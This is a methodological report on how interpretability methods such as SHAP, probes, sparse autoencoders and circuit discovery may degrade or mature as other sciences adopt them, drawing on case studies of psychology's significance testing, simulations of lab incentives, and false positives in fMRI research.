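# How interpretability methods degrade or mature when other disciplines adopt them

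## What interpretability methods are and why methods change when they move between fields

Interpretability methods are techniques for working out how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Computer scientists built them because modern models, especially neural networks, contain millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody set by hand or can simply read. Researchers in other disciplines now use the same techniques to study their own subjects. They train a model on data about patients, genomes or weather, apply an interpretability method to the model, and report the result as a finding about disease, genes or weather. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) lists published examples from neuroscience, psychology, physics, biochemistry, economics, medicine, the earth sciences and sociology.

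*Rule of Thumb* (2026) gives a rough count of how often researchers use interpretability methods for scientific discovery. It searched Scopus, a database of scientific papers, for terms such as "explainable artificial intelligence" and "scientific discovery", and found 1,151 articles. Of these, 56 (4.9%) used the methods for this purpose, and 39 of those 56 used a single tool, SHAP. The 4.9% is a lower bound, because a language model did the first round of filtering and may have missed some relevant articles.

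In this report, a method's source field is the discipline that developed it, and its adopting field is the discipline that takes it up. A method degrades when a growing share of its published uses lead to false or unsupported claims, and it matures when that share falls. Both have happened to older methods that moved between disciplines, so those cases are worth examining before guessing what will happen to interpretability methods.

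### Four families of methods

Feature attribution takes a trained model and one input, such as a patient's record, and returns a score for each feature of that input, such as age or blood pressure. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines the score as the feature's contribution to the prediction for that input. SHAP, the most widely used family of these methods, gets its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

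A probe is a simple model that reads a property from a network's activations, the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes an input. A researcher trains the probe on activations paired with labels, such as whether a review is positive or negative, and measures how accurately it predicts those labels. High accuracy means that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this gap among the known weaknesses of probing.

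Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a dictionary of features from a large collection of activations, without labeled data. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activations have dimensions, but the SAE represents each activation with only a few of them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the aim as finding the sparsest combination of features that still closely reconstructs the original activation. Someone then has to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists bias in this human labeling as one of the main limitations, along with "feature splitting", where one concept is spread over several features.

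A circuit is a part of the network that a researcher proposes as the mechanism behind one behavior. Circuit discovery takes the whole network and a set of inputs that produce the behavior, and returns a subset of neurons and connections. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the subset contain at least one path from input to output. It scores the subset by circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different answer from the full network. This score does not cover the further step of explaining what each part of the circuit computes.

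### Claims about a model and claims about the world

All four methods describe a model, but researchers in a field that adopts them usually want to know about something else. Questions about the model and questions about that other subject can have different correct answers, even for the same model and data.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using data on 25,535 people from an American health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They computed Shapley values in two ways. The "interventional" version breaks the correlations between features before it assigns credit, and it gave BMI none. The "observational" version keeps the correlations, and it gave BMI some credit because BMI correlates with features the model does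 use. Both results are valid. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs the interventional scores, which are true to the model, while a biologist choosing which genes to test next is better off with the observational scores, which are true to the data. Statisticians would say that the two versions have different estimands, meaning that they set out to estimate different quantities.

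Many scientific papers claim that a feature belongs to the mechanism, which is a stronger claim than that an explanation is true to the data. A model that uses barometer readings to forecast storms may do so very well, and an attribution method will correctly rank the barometer first, but barometers do not cause storms. Oh and Jin turn this familiar worry into a general argument. Scientists check that a model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match outcomes, and that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the model. Neither check takes the structure of the phenomenon as an input, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not establish that a feature belongs to the mechanism, and a better interpretability method will not change that.

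*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) takes a less strict view. It defends using interpretability to learn about the world, given a proper theory of when the inference succeeds, and cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that such knowledge is possible as long as one can assess the link between model and phenomenon. This is closer to Oh and Jin's position than it looks, because they accept that explanations can supply candidate hypotheses when prior theory, comparable systems or experiments support them. They require that support to come from outside the model, and the main difference between good and bad use seems to be whether the adopting field obtains it.

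### Four ideas for telling findings from artifacts

Multiple comparisons are the simplest way to go wrong. Suppose a biologist tests 1,000 genes for a link with a drug response, at the usual 5% threshold, and in truth none of them matters. About 50 will pass anyway. The bluntest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so that each gene has to clear 0.005%. (A well-known demonstration in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs in a brain scanner turned on exactly this omission.)

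A negative control is a run of the full analysis on a case where the researcher knows the effect is absent, so any effect it finds is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports one on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe on its activations to separate positive sentences from negative ones. The probe still beat chance. The randomized network is a null model, a version of the system with the structure of interest removed. It is a much better baseline than chance, because a probe that scores well above chance on a trained network, but no better than on a random one, has not found anything the network learned.

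In a positive control, the researcher knows the right answer and checks whether the method recovers it. Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a model and ranked the genes by two versions of the Shapley value, observational and interventional. Both versions found more of the 40 genes than a random ordering would, and the observational version found more than the interventional one. A real drug response is surely more complicated than this sum, so passing the test is a minimum requirement.

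An explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation fits the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). The network was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit in it, and they found 85 that reproduced the behavior perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 valid ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Choosing the simplest circuit still did not leave a single explanation. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations. Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a large model, so the severity of the problem at scale is unknown, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger image classifier, which suggests that the problem is not limited to tiny networks.

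### How to measure degrading and maturing

No field publishes the share of its claims that are false, so anyone who says a method has degraded is relying on a proxy for that share.

Error rates on negative controls are the most direct measure of whether a method has degraded. Researchers run a field's standard analysis many times on data with no real effect and count how often it reports one. If the nominal error rate is 5% and the measured rate is 30%, the procedure is broken. This test misses problems in how people use the procedure, such as trying six versions and reporting one.

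Surveys of practice over time capture more of that. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. For small effects it averaged 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no upward trend (R² = 0.00097), although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had published a much-cited complaint about low power in 1962. A survey like this measures researchers' habits, and it takes a further argument to show that bad habits lead to false claims.

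Replication comes closest to measuring the quantity of interest, and success rates can be very low. Gigerenzer (2018), in *Statistical Rituals*, cites two drug-industry efforts in which scientists at Amgen reproduced 6 of 53 "landmark" findings and Bayer reproduced the results of 14 of 67 projects. But replication is slow and expensive, the people who do it choose what to repeat, and an attempt can fail because of its own errors.

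On its own, a rise in retractions and corrections is weak evidence that a field's work is getting worse or better, because there may be more errors or researchers may have started checking for them. Smaldino and McElreath note that journals with higher impact factors retract more papers, and suspect that this is partly because more people scrutinize them.

### Three accounts of why methods change in transfer

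The sociologist Joan Fujimura offers an account of why methods travel at all. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Fujimura follows American cancer researchers as they took up recombinant DNA techniques, the tools for cutting, copying and reading DNA. These began as craft work. Separating DNA fragments by weight in a centrifuge took "golden hands", and few laboratories tried until manufacturers sold standard equipment for the job. By 1982 there was a published manual of recipes, and companies sold the enzymes by mail order. The tools came bundled with a theory, that normal genes in the cell can turn into cancer genes ("oncogenes"), and the theory told newcomers what to do with the tools: find a protein, clone its gene, sequence it, publish. Fujimura calls such projects "doable problems" and the bundle of theory and tools a standardized package. The US National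 Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987. (The agency only created the category in 1983, so relabeling may account for some of the growth.)

Packaging turns tacit knowledge into routine by simplifying the procedure and removing the context in which its developers made it work. That makes the procedure easy to learn, but presumably also removes much of the developers' sense of when not to trust it. Fujimura does not say that cancer research got worse. In one of the paper's examples, a student with no sequencing experience correctly sequenced about 1,000 bases of DNA in seven months. But an attendee at a cell biology conference told Fujimura that most of the audience for a talk promoting oncogenes could not judge the difficulties in the data. SHAP looks a good deal like a standardized package, because anyone can download the software, it has a theorem behind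 it, and users can ask which features matter in any dataset.

Gigerenzer describes how statistical testing changed when psychology adopted it from two rival schools. Ronald Fisher tested a single hypothesis, the null, with no specified alternative, and wanted researchers to use judgment in interpreting the result. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson required two precise hypotheses, with the rates of both kinds of error fixed before the experiment. Most textbook writers in psychology, few of them statisticians, combined the two approaches without naming their originators or mentioning that they disagreed. Gigerenzer calls the result the "null ritual". Researchers set up a null hypothesis of no difference without saying what their own hypothesis predicts, then reject the null at the 5% level and accept their own. They always follow this procedure, which neither school would have approved. Before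 1940 few articles in psychology reported significance tests, but by 1955 and 1956 more than 80% of articles in four leading journals did.

Surveys provide evidence that people believe in the ritual and are not merely going along with it. A p-value of 0.01 means that data at least this extreme would turn up 1% of the time if the null hypothesis were true. Many people wrongly think it means that a repeat of the study would succeed 99% of the time. Pooling several surveys, some of which asked the parallel question about confidence intervals, Gigerenzer finds this mistake among 20% of psychologists who taught statistics or methodology, 39% of other academic psychologists and 66% of students. Some of the surveys had response rates of 10% or less, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but there is no obvious reason why people who held the mistaken belief would have been more likely to respond.

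Replication Index's *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025), a blog post that grew out of a long discussion with ChatGPT, argues that psychologists never used a hybrid of the two approaches, only Fisher's, since they hardly ever calculated power or specified an alternative hypothesis. The disagreement matters little here, because in both accounts psychologists left out the parts that required thought before the data came in.

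The third account needs neither packages nor confusion. Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation of 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats, and asked what happens if laboratories that publish more get copied more. Each laboratory has a power $W$, its chance of detecting a true effect, and an effort $e$ between 1 and 100, which stands for all the care that keeps false positives down. Every time step goes like this:

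1. A laboratory starts a study with probability $h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$. Careful work is slower.
2. It either repeats a published finding or, more often, picks a new hypothesis. One new hypothesis in ten is true.
3. It runs the test. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability $W$, a false one with probability $\alpha = W/(1+(1-W)e)$. More effort means fewer false positives.
4. It publishes. New positive results always get in and new negative results never do. A new finding earns 1 point.
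5. One laboratory closes, the oldest of ten drawn at random. The highest scorer in another random ten founds a new one, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes.

The formulas are simple enough to work through by hand. With power at 0.8 and only new hypotheses, they give the following.

| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false |
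|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting value) | 0.63 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.77 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 (minimum) | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes about two and a half times as much. It makes slightly more true discoveries per step because it runs more studies, but false ones far outnumber them. Selection favors laboratories that publish more, so in the simulations with power held fixed, average effort fell and the share of false findings rose. When power could change and effort could not, power and the false-positive rate both drifted to 100%, so every study gave a positive result. Smaldino and McElreath call that case unrealistic.

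They then tested whether replication could solve the problem, under conditions that favored it. Replications were always published and earned half a point, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 points. Effort still collapsed. Forcing half of all studies to be replications slowed the fall but didn't stop it. Effort fell because the new laboratory in step 5 copies a top scorer, and the top scorers are careless laboratories that happened not to get caught. This happens even when there is enough replication for careful laboratories to do better on average.

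Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) replicated this part of the paper in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. They rebuilt the model from its written description and found a bug in the original program, which ignored each laboratory's own replication rate. With the bug fixed, replication rises to nearly 100% of studies, because sloppy replications are an easy way to publish, and then falls again once sloppy new research becomes more rewarding. Effort still collapses. The original authors published a correction (2023), a fair example of a correction that signals health.

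A simulation can show that a mechanism could work, but it gives little evidence of how strongly it works in a given discipline. Smaldino and McElreath think their result holds if either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort raises output, though they did not run a full sensitivity analysis. Later models loosen their assumptions. Stewart and Plotkin's *The natural selection of good science* (2020) drops the assumption that effort doesn't affect true positives, so the effort that removes false positives also removes some true ones. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens examine how common or prestigious negative results would have to become to slow the decline, and conclude that reform can help.

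Gigerenzer classes Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 model as a "strategic" explanation, in which scientists game the system. This is a misreading, because the simulated laboratories have no strategy. Gigerenzer argues that a scientist who was gaming the system would run high-powered studies to be sure of a significant result, so persistently low power points to ritual. Smaldino and McElreath answer, in effect, that low-powered studies take few resources, so a laboratory can run many of them. Persistently low power is therefore consistent with both accounts and doesn't favor either. The accounts also combine naturally, since a textbook writer can garble a method in good faith and the garbled version can then survive because it yields papers. Smaldino and McElreath nearly make this point when they observe that misunderstandings that hurt careers are much less common than misunderstandings that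 produce positive results.

None of the three accounts specifically addresses methods moving between disciplines, but we can infer that such a move probably strengthens each mechanism. The adopting field receives the package without its developers, its textbook writers are further from the original dispute, and its reviewers are less likely to notice which checks an author skipped, so skipping them carries less risk.

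### The selection problem

Testing these accounts on well-known transfers would be a mistake, because memorable failures are overrepresented among them. People remember the dead salmon study because it is funny, but a discipline that imported a method and set sensible standards produces no memorable story. Ten remembered failures could mean a failure rate of 90% or 9%, depending on how many uneventful transfers nobody wrote about.

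People forget failures too. Smaldino and McElreath point out that absurd false discoveries are easy to spot, but that most false discoveries are not absurd. A method that produces plausible wrong answers for thirty years may never become known as a failure, so it is unclear whether the remembered cases overstate or understate how often methods degrade. Forecasters need cases chosen for some reason other than fame, including ones like genetics and crystallography, where standards held. For every case, they need to ask what the adopting field received, what it left behind and what it rewarded.

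## Brain imaging: false positives in fMRI and what was repaired

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in the living brain. Physicists and statisticians developed most of the tools, and psychologists began using them in large numbers in the 1990s. fMRI is one of the famous cases of a method moving between disciplines. Its users have measured their own error rates and surveyed their own practices several times, so we can trace what happened in some detail.

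### From scanner to brain map

An fMRI scanner measures a magnetic signal that depends on how much oxygen the blood carries. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, so the signal is a delayed and indirect measure of brain activity. The scanner records it separately in each voxel, a small cube 1 to 5 millimeters on a side, and takes a new image every two or three seconds. A single image has 40,000 to 500,000 voxels, according to Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, although some lie outside the brain.

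In a typical experiment, a person alternates between two tasks, such as reading words and looking at meaningless patterns. Software then smooths the images, averaging each voxel with its neighbors to reduce noise, and warps each person's brain scan to fit a standard template. It then fits a separate regression for each voxel to test whether the signal there differed between the tasks. The colored patches in a published brain image are the voxels whose tests passed some threshold.

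Psychologists could do all this without mastering the physics or the statistics, because it came in software packages. Yeung (2018) examined 388 papers from 2017 in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, and 352 of them used SPM, FSL or AFNI. These are standardized packages in Fujimura's sense, and they included a safeguard against multiple comparisons. The usual safeguard is based on Gaussian random field theory, which predicts how often smooth random noise will produce peaks and blobs of a given size. Statisticians were applying it to brain scans by 1992. Psychologists therefore received the safeguard along with the method, but could leave it off.

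### The salmon

Many users left off the correction for multiple comparisons and relied on a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel. A human brain takes up about 60,000 voxels, so on average 60 of them will pass by chance, even though this threshold is 50 times stricter than the usual 5%.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran a negative control, like the test on a randomized BERT network. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with 12 seconds of rest while the scanner took 140 images. They used SPM to compare the photograph and rest periods, with a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, including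 a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. No voxels remained significant after either of two corrections for multiple comparisons, even at a lenient corrected threshold of 25%.

Testing 8,064 voxels at a threshold of 0.001 should produce about 8 false positives by chance, and the salmon had 16. If the voxels were independent, a count that high would occur only about 1% of the time. But smoothing spreads noise across neighboring voxels, so false positives cluster and their number varies widely from scan to scan. The analysis also did not account for noise that persists from one image to the next, which can make p-values too small. Multiple comparisons explain why a dead fish had any active voxels, and smoothing and persistent noise may explain why it had more than expected.

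One scan of one fish can prove that a procedure can produce false positives, but it can't measure how often this happens. Bennett, Wolford and Miller also concede in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging* (2009) that the result applies only to the analysis of a single subject, and most studies combine data from a group.

### How many papers skipped the correction

In the journal version of the salmon paper, Bennett and colleagues counted fMRI papers from 2008 in five journals and found that 143 of 490 (29%) had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The share ranged from 25% in *Human Brain Mapping* to 40% in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, though the 40% is based on only 25 papers. (Bennett, Wolford and Miller give the range across journals as 25 to 30%, which includes the overall 29% but not the 40%.) Also in 2008, Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues told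 authors in *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* to always describe the multiple testing problem and account for it.

Yeung's 2018 paper compares its own count with three others. Carp sampled papers from PubMed, a biomedical database. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* (Guo, Parlar and colleagues, 2014) looked at clinical research, and Woo and colleagues looked at leading journals.

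| Survey | Years covered | Papers | Share with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carp | 2007–2012 | 241 | 41% |
| Bennett and colleagues | 2008 | 490 | 29% |
| Guo and colleagues | 2010–2011 | 100 | 19% |
| Woo and colleagues | 2010–2011 | 814 | 6% |
| Yeung | 2017 | 388 | 4.4% |

The samples don't support reading these figures as a steady decline. The years Carp surveyed include those covered by the next three surveys. Guo and Woo cover the same two years, but their figures differ by a factor of three, so the difference must come from which papers they picked. Woo's team searched for papers that contained the word "threshold", and authors who discuss their threshold are presumably more likely to have corrected it.

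The fairest comparison is probably between Carp and Yeung, because Yeung modeled the search on earlier surveys, including Carp's, and found papers in 125 journals. Differences in sampling could hardly explain a fall from 41% to 4.4%, so practice very likely improved. These figures don't show when it improved or how much the salmon study contributed.

### When the correction itself is wrong

A study that corrects for multiple comparisons can still have a high false positive rate if the correction doesn't work. The two main methods are voxelwise and clusterwise correction. Voxelwise correction makes the threshold for every voxel strict enough that the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain is 5%. This misses many real effects, so most researchers test clusters instead. They keep every voxel that passes a looser threshold, called the cluster-defining threshold, usually p < 0.01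 or p < 0.001. Then they test whether any connected group of the remaining voxels is larger than noise would produce.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested whether the error rate of these procedures really is 5%. They took public scans of healthy people resting in the scanner and analyzed them as if the people had been performing a task. They drew groups at random and ran the standard group analyses in SPM, FSL and AFNI. Since there was no task, any significant result was a false positive. Across 3 million such analyses, voxelwise correction was safe, with error rates often below 5%, but clusterwise correction was not. *Errata for Cluster failure* (Nichols, NISOx blog, 2016) puts the clusterwise error rate at 50% or more with the looser threshold of p < 0.01. With p < 0.001, the rate was much lower but almost always above 5%.

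Random field theory predicts how large a cluster noise will produce from how strongly the noise in one voxel resembles the noise some distance away. The main fault was the software's assumption that this resemblance falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so noise forms large clusters more often than the theory predicts. The error is largest at the looser threshold because that threshold produces large clusters, whose size depends on the resemblance at distances where the curve is wrong.

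A permutation test avoids the assumption. The researcher shuffles people between groups thousands of times, records the largest cluster each time, and compares the real result with those clusters. This held the error rate at 5% when comparing two groups. It sometimes failed with a single group. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced this to artifacts in the scans, including signals from large veins.

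Some critics said the pretend tasks were unrealistic, so the 2018 paper used new ones, including one that randomized the timing for each person. Error rates were no lower. Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping using random field theory*, objected that the method fails only with a loose threshold, and that this was well known. Friston is one of the creators of SPM, and people who develop such software may well have known it. But FSL's default threshold was p < 0.01, and thousands of papers used that or a looser one.

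How many thousands became a dispute of its own. The 2016 paper said that its results called into question some 40,000 studies, and Discover's *Cluster Failure* describes the many headlines that followed, implying that all of fMRI was suspect. The figure was an estimate of the entire fMRI literature. Nichols publicly regretted it and worked out a better one:

- 40,000 papers, of which 80% contain original data
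- 59% of those correct for multiple comparisons
- 79% of those test clusters
- 24% of those use a threshold of p = 0.01 or looser

This comes to about 3,600 papers. The journal first declined to print a correction because it concerned interpretation, not fact, but later agreed. In 2018 the same team estimated the number at about 2,500 out of 23,000.

The same arithmetic gives about 13,000 papers with no correction at all with Carp's 41%, and under 2,000 with Woo's 6%. The higher figure would be a much bigger problem, but the size of the uncorrected literature is quite uncertain.

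Being on the list does not by itself make a paper wrong. Eklund and colleagues suggest distrusting clusters that only just reach significance, but they say large clusters with p-values far below 5% could survive a better analysis. Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada were hopeful about the papers that used the stricter threshold, of which there were about 8,500 (*Which Findings from the Functional Neuromaging Literature Can We Trust?*, 2016).

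### The force of defaults

Researchers could have protected themselves against false positives by changing one number in the software. Nichols published a breakdown of Woo's data by software package, so papers from 2010 and 2011 can be compared with Yeung's sample from 2017. The table shows the share of clusterwise studies that met the recommended threshold of p = 0.001 or stricter.

| Package | Default threshold | 2010–2011 | 2017 |
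|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 74.5% (222 of 298) | 70.9% |
| AFNI | none | 26.3% (15 of 57) | 37.6% |
| FSL | 0.01 | 20.6% (14 of 68) | 23.1% |

In the earlier period, 69% of SPM studies used exactly 0.001 and 65% of FSL studies used exactly 0.01, the default in each package. Laboratories don't choose their software at random, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between them. But many users probably kept the default without thinking it through.

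Only AFNI, which had no default, shows much improvement, and there are so few papers that the improvement could be chance. Yeung searched in July 2017, a year after *Cluster failure* appeared, which is too early to judge its effect because many of the studies must have been under way before it was published. But Woo and colleagues had recommended p < 0.001 in 2014, and their advice seems to have had little effect on FSL users. Maintainers can probably do more by changing a default than researchers can by publishing a methods paper advising thousands of users to change it themselves.

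### Circular analysis

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people who are more upset by rejection show more activity in some part of the brain. Many studies of this kind correlated people's questionnaire scores with the activity of every voxel, then reported the correlation in only the voxels where it was high. This circular analysis uses the same data to choose the voxels and to measure the effect, so any noise that helps a voxel get chosen also makes the effect look larger.

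Vul and colleagues became suspicious because the published correlations were too good. Noisy measurements weaken a correlation, on average, according to the formula

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009) puts the reliability of personality scales at 0.8 or less and that of fMRI at 0.7 or less. Even a perfect relationship should then show up as a correlation of at most about 0.74, yet papers in leading journals reported 0.88 and 0.96. A survey about the methods of 55 papers got answers for 53, of which 28 had used a circular analysis. The *Reply to comments* (2009) adds that 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from such analyses.

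One simulation generated pure noise for ten people and 10,000 voxels, then selected the voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01. With ten people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass, so the average among the selected voxels is guaranteed to be high, and a plot of the result looks like a solid finding.

A proper correction for multiple comparisons can establish that some correlation exists, but its reported size is still inflated. In the one reanalysis that Vul and colleagues knew of, a correlation of 0.81 fell to 0.56 when researchers used one set of data to choose the voxels and another to measure the effect. The share of variance explained fell from 66% to 31%.

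Matthew Lieberman and other critics replied that nobody had meant the correlations to estimate the size of an effect, only to describe regions that had passed a test. This is hard to reconcile with how researchers talked about them. Vul and colleagues found one paper that directly compared a circular correlation with an ordinary one, and a press release in which a researcher called such correlations "insanely strong".

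Yarkoni (2009) made a better objection in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*. He agreed that the correlations were inflated but mostly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. In a small study, only a very large correlation can pass a strict threshold, so any correlation that passes is probably an overestimate. Vul and colleagues confirmed that smaller studies in their survey had larger correlations, whether or not the analysis was circular. Stricter correction therefore reduces false positives but makes the surviving effects look even bigger.

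### Reverse inference

A study can correctly detect activity in a brain region and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, describes "reverse inference", in which a researcher sees activity in a region, recalls that earlier studies found the region active during some mental process, and concludes that the process occurred. One study of rats found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, during nursing than after cocaine, and inferred that nursing pups is more rewarding than cocaine. This kind of inference, which Poldrack admits to having used himself, is weak if many other processes activate the same region.

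Poldrack found that activity in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, is weak evidence that a task engages language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%), so activity was about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. A researcher who initially saw a 50% chance that a task engaged language should raise that estimate to 69% after seeing the activity. Starting from 20%, the estimate should rise only to about 36%.

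These figures depend on the size of the region. A cube 4 millimeters wide gave a ratio of 4.5, and one 40 millimeters wide gave 1.7. They also depend on the database's coarse categories, since "language" covers many different processes. But the general point holds for any region and threshold, and it resembles the gap between model and world that Oh and Jin describe.

### The case for lenient thresholds

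In 2009 Lieberman and Cunningham defended uncorrected thresholds. According to Yeung (2024) in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, they argued that researchers worried too much about false positives and too little about missed effects. They reasoned that later studies and meta-analyses would weed out false positives, but nobody would follow up an effect that was never reported. They recommended p < 0.005 with a minimum cluster of 10 or 20 voxels, which their simulations suggested was roughly equivalent to holding the share of false findings at 5%.

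They were right that strict correction misses real signals. Bennett, Wolford and Miller simulated an image containing a real signal, and an uncorrected test detected 80% of it, while the Bonferroni correction detected only 16%. But a less strict correction, which limits the share of reported findings that are false, detected 54%. A researcher who wants more power can also set a looser corrected threshold, such as 10%, and report it. Readers then know the error rate, which they can't tell from an arbitrary cluster size.

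They also doubted that false positives get weeded out, because failed replications are hard to publish. Miller once compared brain activity during true and false memories, found nothing that survived correction, and never published the result. Another group published a similar study with an uncorrected threshold, and later studies kept reporting different patterns that were hard to replicate. This is one anecdote from an interested party, but it fits the publication incentives that Smaldino and McElreath built into their model.

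The recommended thresholds appear to produce far more false positives than their defenders thought. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested a stricter rule, p < 0.001 with 10 voxels, and found at least one false cluster in 50 to 90% of analyses with nearly every program. Some researchers had believed that a looser rule, p < 0.005 with 10 voxels, gave a false alarm rate below one in a million. According to Vul and colleagues, those researchers had misread a 1995 paper by Forman and colleagues, whose calculations applied to two-dimensional slices, not whole brains.

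The two sides were partly measuring different things. In a study with many real effects, one false cluster among twenty would do little harm, even if at least one was nearly certain to appear. But that defense depends on estimating the share of false findings in each dataset, which can't be done with a fixed rule.

Yeung (2024) examined how researchers were using Lieberman and Cunningham's article a decade after it was published. Of 225 papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited the article, 152 cited it to justify a statistical threshold. Only 30 of those used a threshold the article recommended. Another 44 used a proper correction, and 78 used some other uncorrected threshold, mostly without explaining why. The article's simulations also assumed a particular voxel size and amount of smoothing, and no paper matched both of these and the threshold.

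Many of the 78 papers used p < 0.001, a stricter threshold for each voxel than the article recommended, so the researchers seem to have wanted a citation for their threshold, not simply an easier test. Some papers even cited the article to justify thresholds for other techniques, such as recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which its simulations had not covered. Papers that cite this article are not a fair sample of fMRI research, but they are a good example of researchers continuing to cite a recommendation without observing its conditions.

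### What better tools and larger samples changed

Data sharing made the most important check possible. Scanning is expensive, so before public collections existed, researchers mostly tested their statistics on simulated data, which did not reproduce the noise of a real brain. Eklund's team used scans of 499 people that other laboratories had posted. A common file layout, the Brain Imaging Data Structure, now makes such data easier to reuse. OpenNeuro stores raw scans, NeuroVault stores full statistical maps, and fMRIPrep standardizes the early processing steps. SPM, FSL and AFNI users can all run permutation tests. The journal *NeuroImage: Clinical* rejects papers that draw conclusions from uncorrected p-values.

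A common format still leaves researchers many choices about analysis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions and asked them to test the same nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular regions. No two teams analyzed the data the same way, and their answers varied considerably. Some teams reached different conclusions even though their brain maps were very similar before they applied a threshold. Combining all the teams' maps produced a consensus about which regions were active, so the teams' results agreed more than their yes-or-no answers suggested.

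Standard pipelines can reduce this variation, but a standard choice can be a bad one, as FSL's default was. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, still call the root causes of the variation an open question, and they have released results from 24 typical pipelines on 1,080 people so that others can look for them. Shared data help less with reverse inference, because researchers can use a database to check how selective a region is but may not think to do so.

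Samples have grown slowly. The median was 33 people in the 2017 papers Yeung surveyed, compared with 28.5 in an earlier count of studies from 2015. Marek and colleagues (2022) argued that research linking brain differences to personal traits needs thousands of participants. Using data on several thousand American children, they correlated brain structure and connectivity with 41 measures of demographics, cognition and mental health. The median correlation was about 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06.

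A study needs about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 at the 5% significance level, and more if it corrects for multiple comparisons. With 33 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant at that level. If the true correlation is 0.06, every significant result will overstate it at least fivefold, even if the analysis isn't circular and corrects perfectly for multiple comparisons.

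Other researchers have since replied that this conclusion doesn't apply to all fMRI studies, and that studies with fewer than 100 people can be robust, depending on what they measure. They have a point, since comparing two tasks within the same person is much easier than explaining differences between people, and the effects can be far larger. A small sample may be enough to find which parts of the brain respond to reading, but much too small to explain why one person is more anxious than another.

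## Network analysis in medicine, sociology and psychology

Network analysis describes a system as a set of things and the connections between them. Sociologists developed much of it to study friendships, and physicists later used it on power grids and the internet. In the 2000s and 2010s, medical researchers and psychologists adopted it to study obesity, epidemics and mental illness. The more serious errors in network analysis came from researchers misinterpreting correct calculations, whereas many of the errors in brain imaging came from one step of the analysis that better software could repair.

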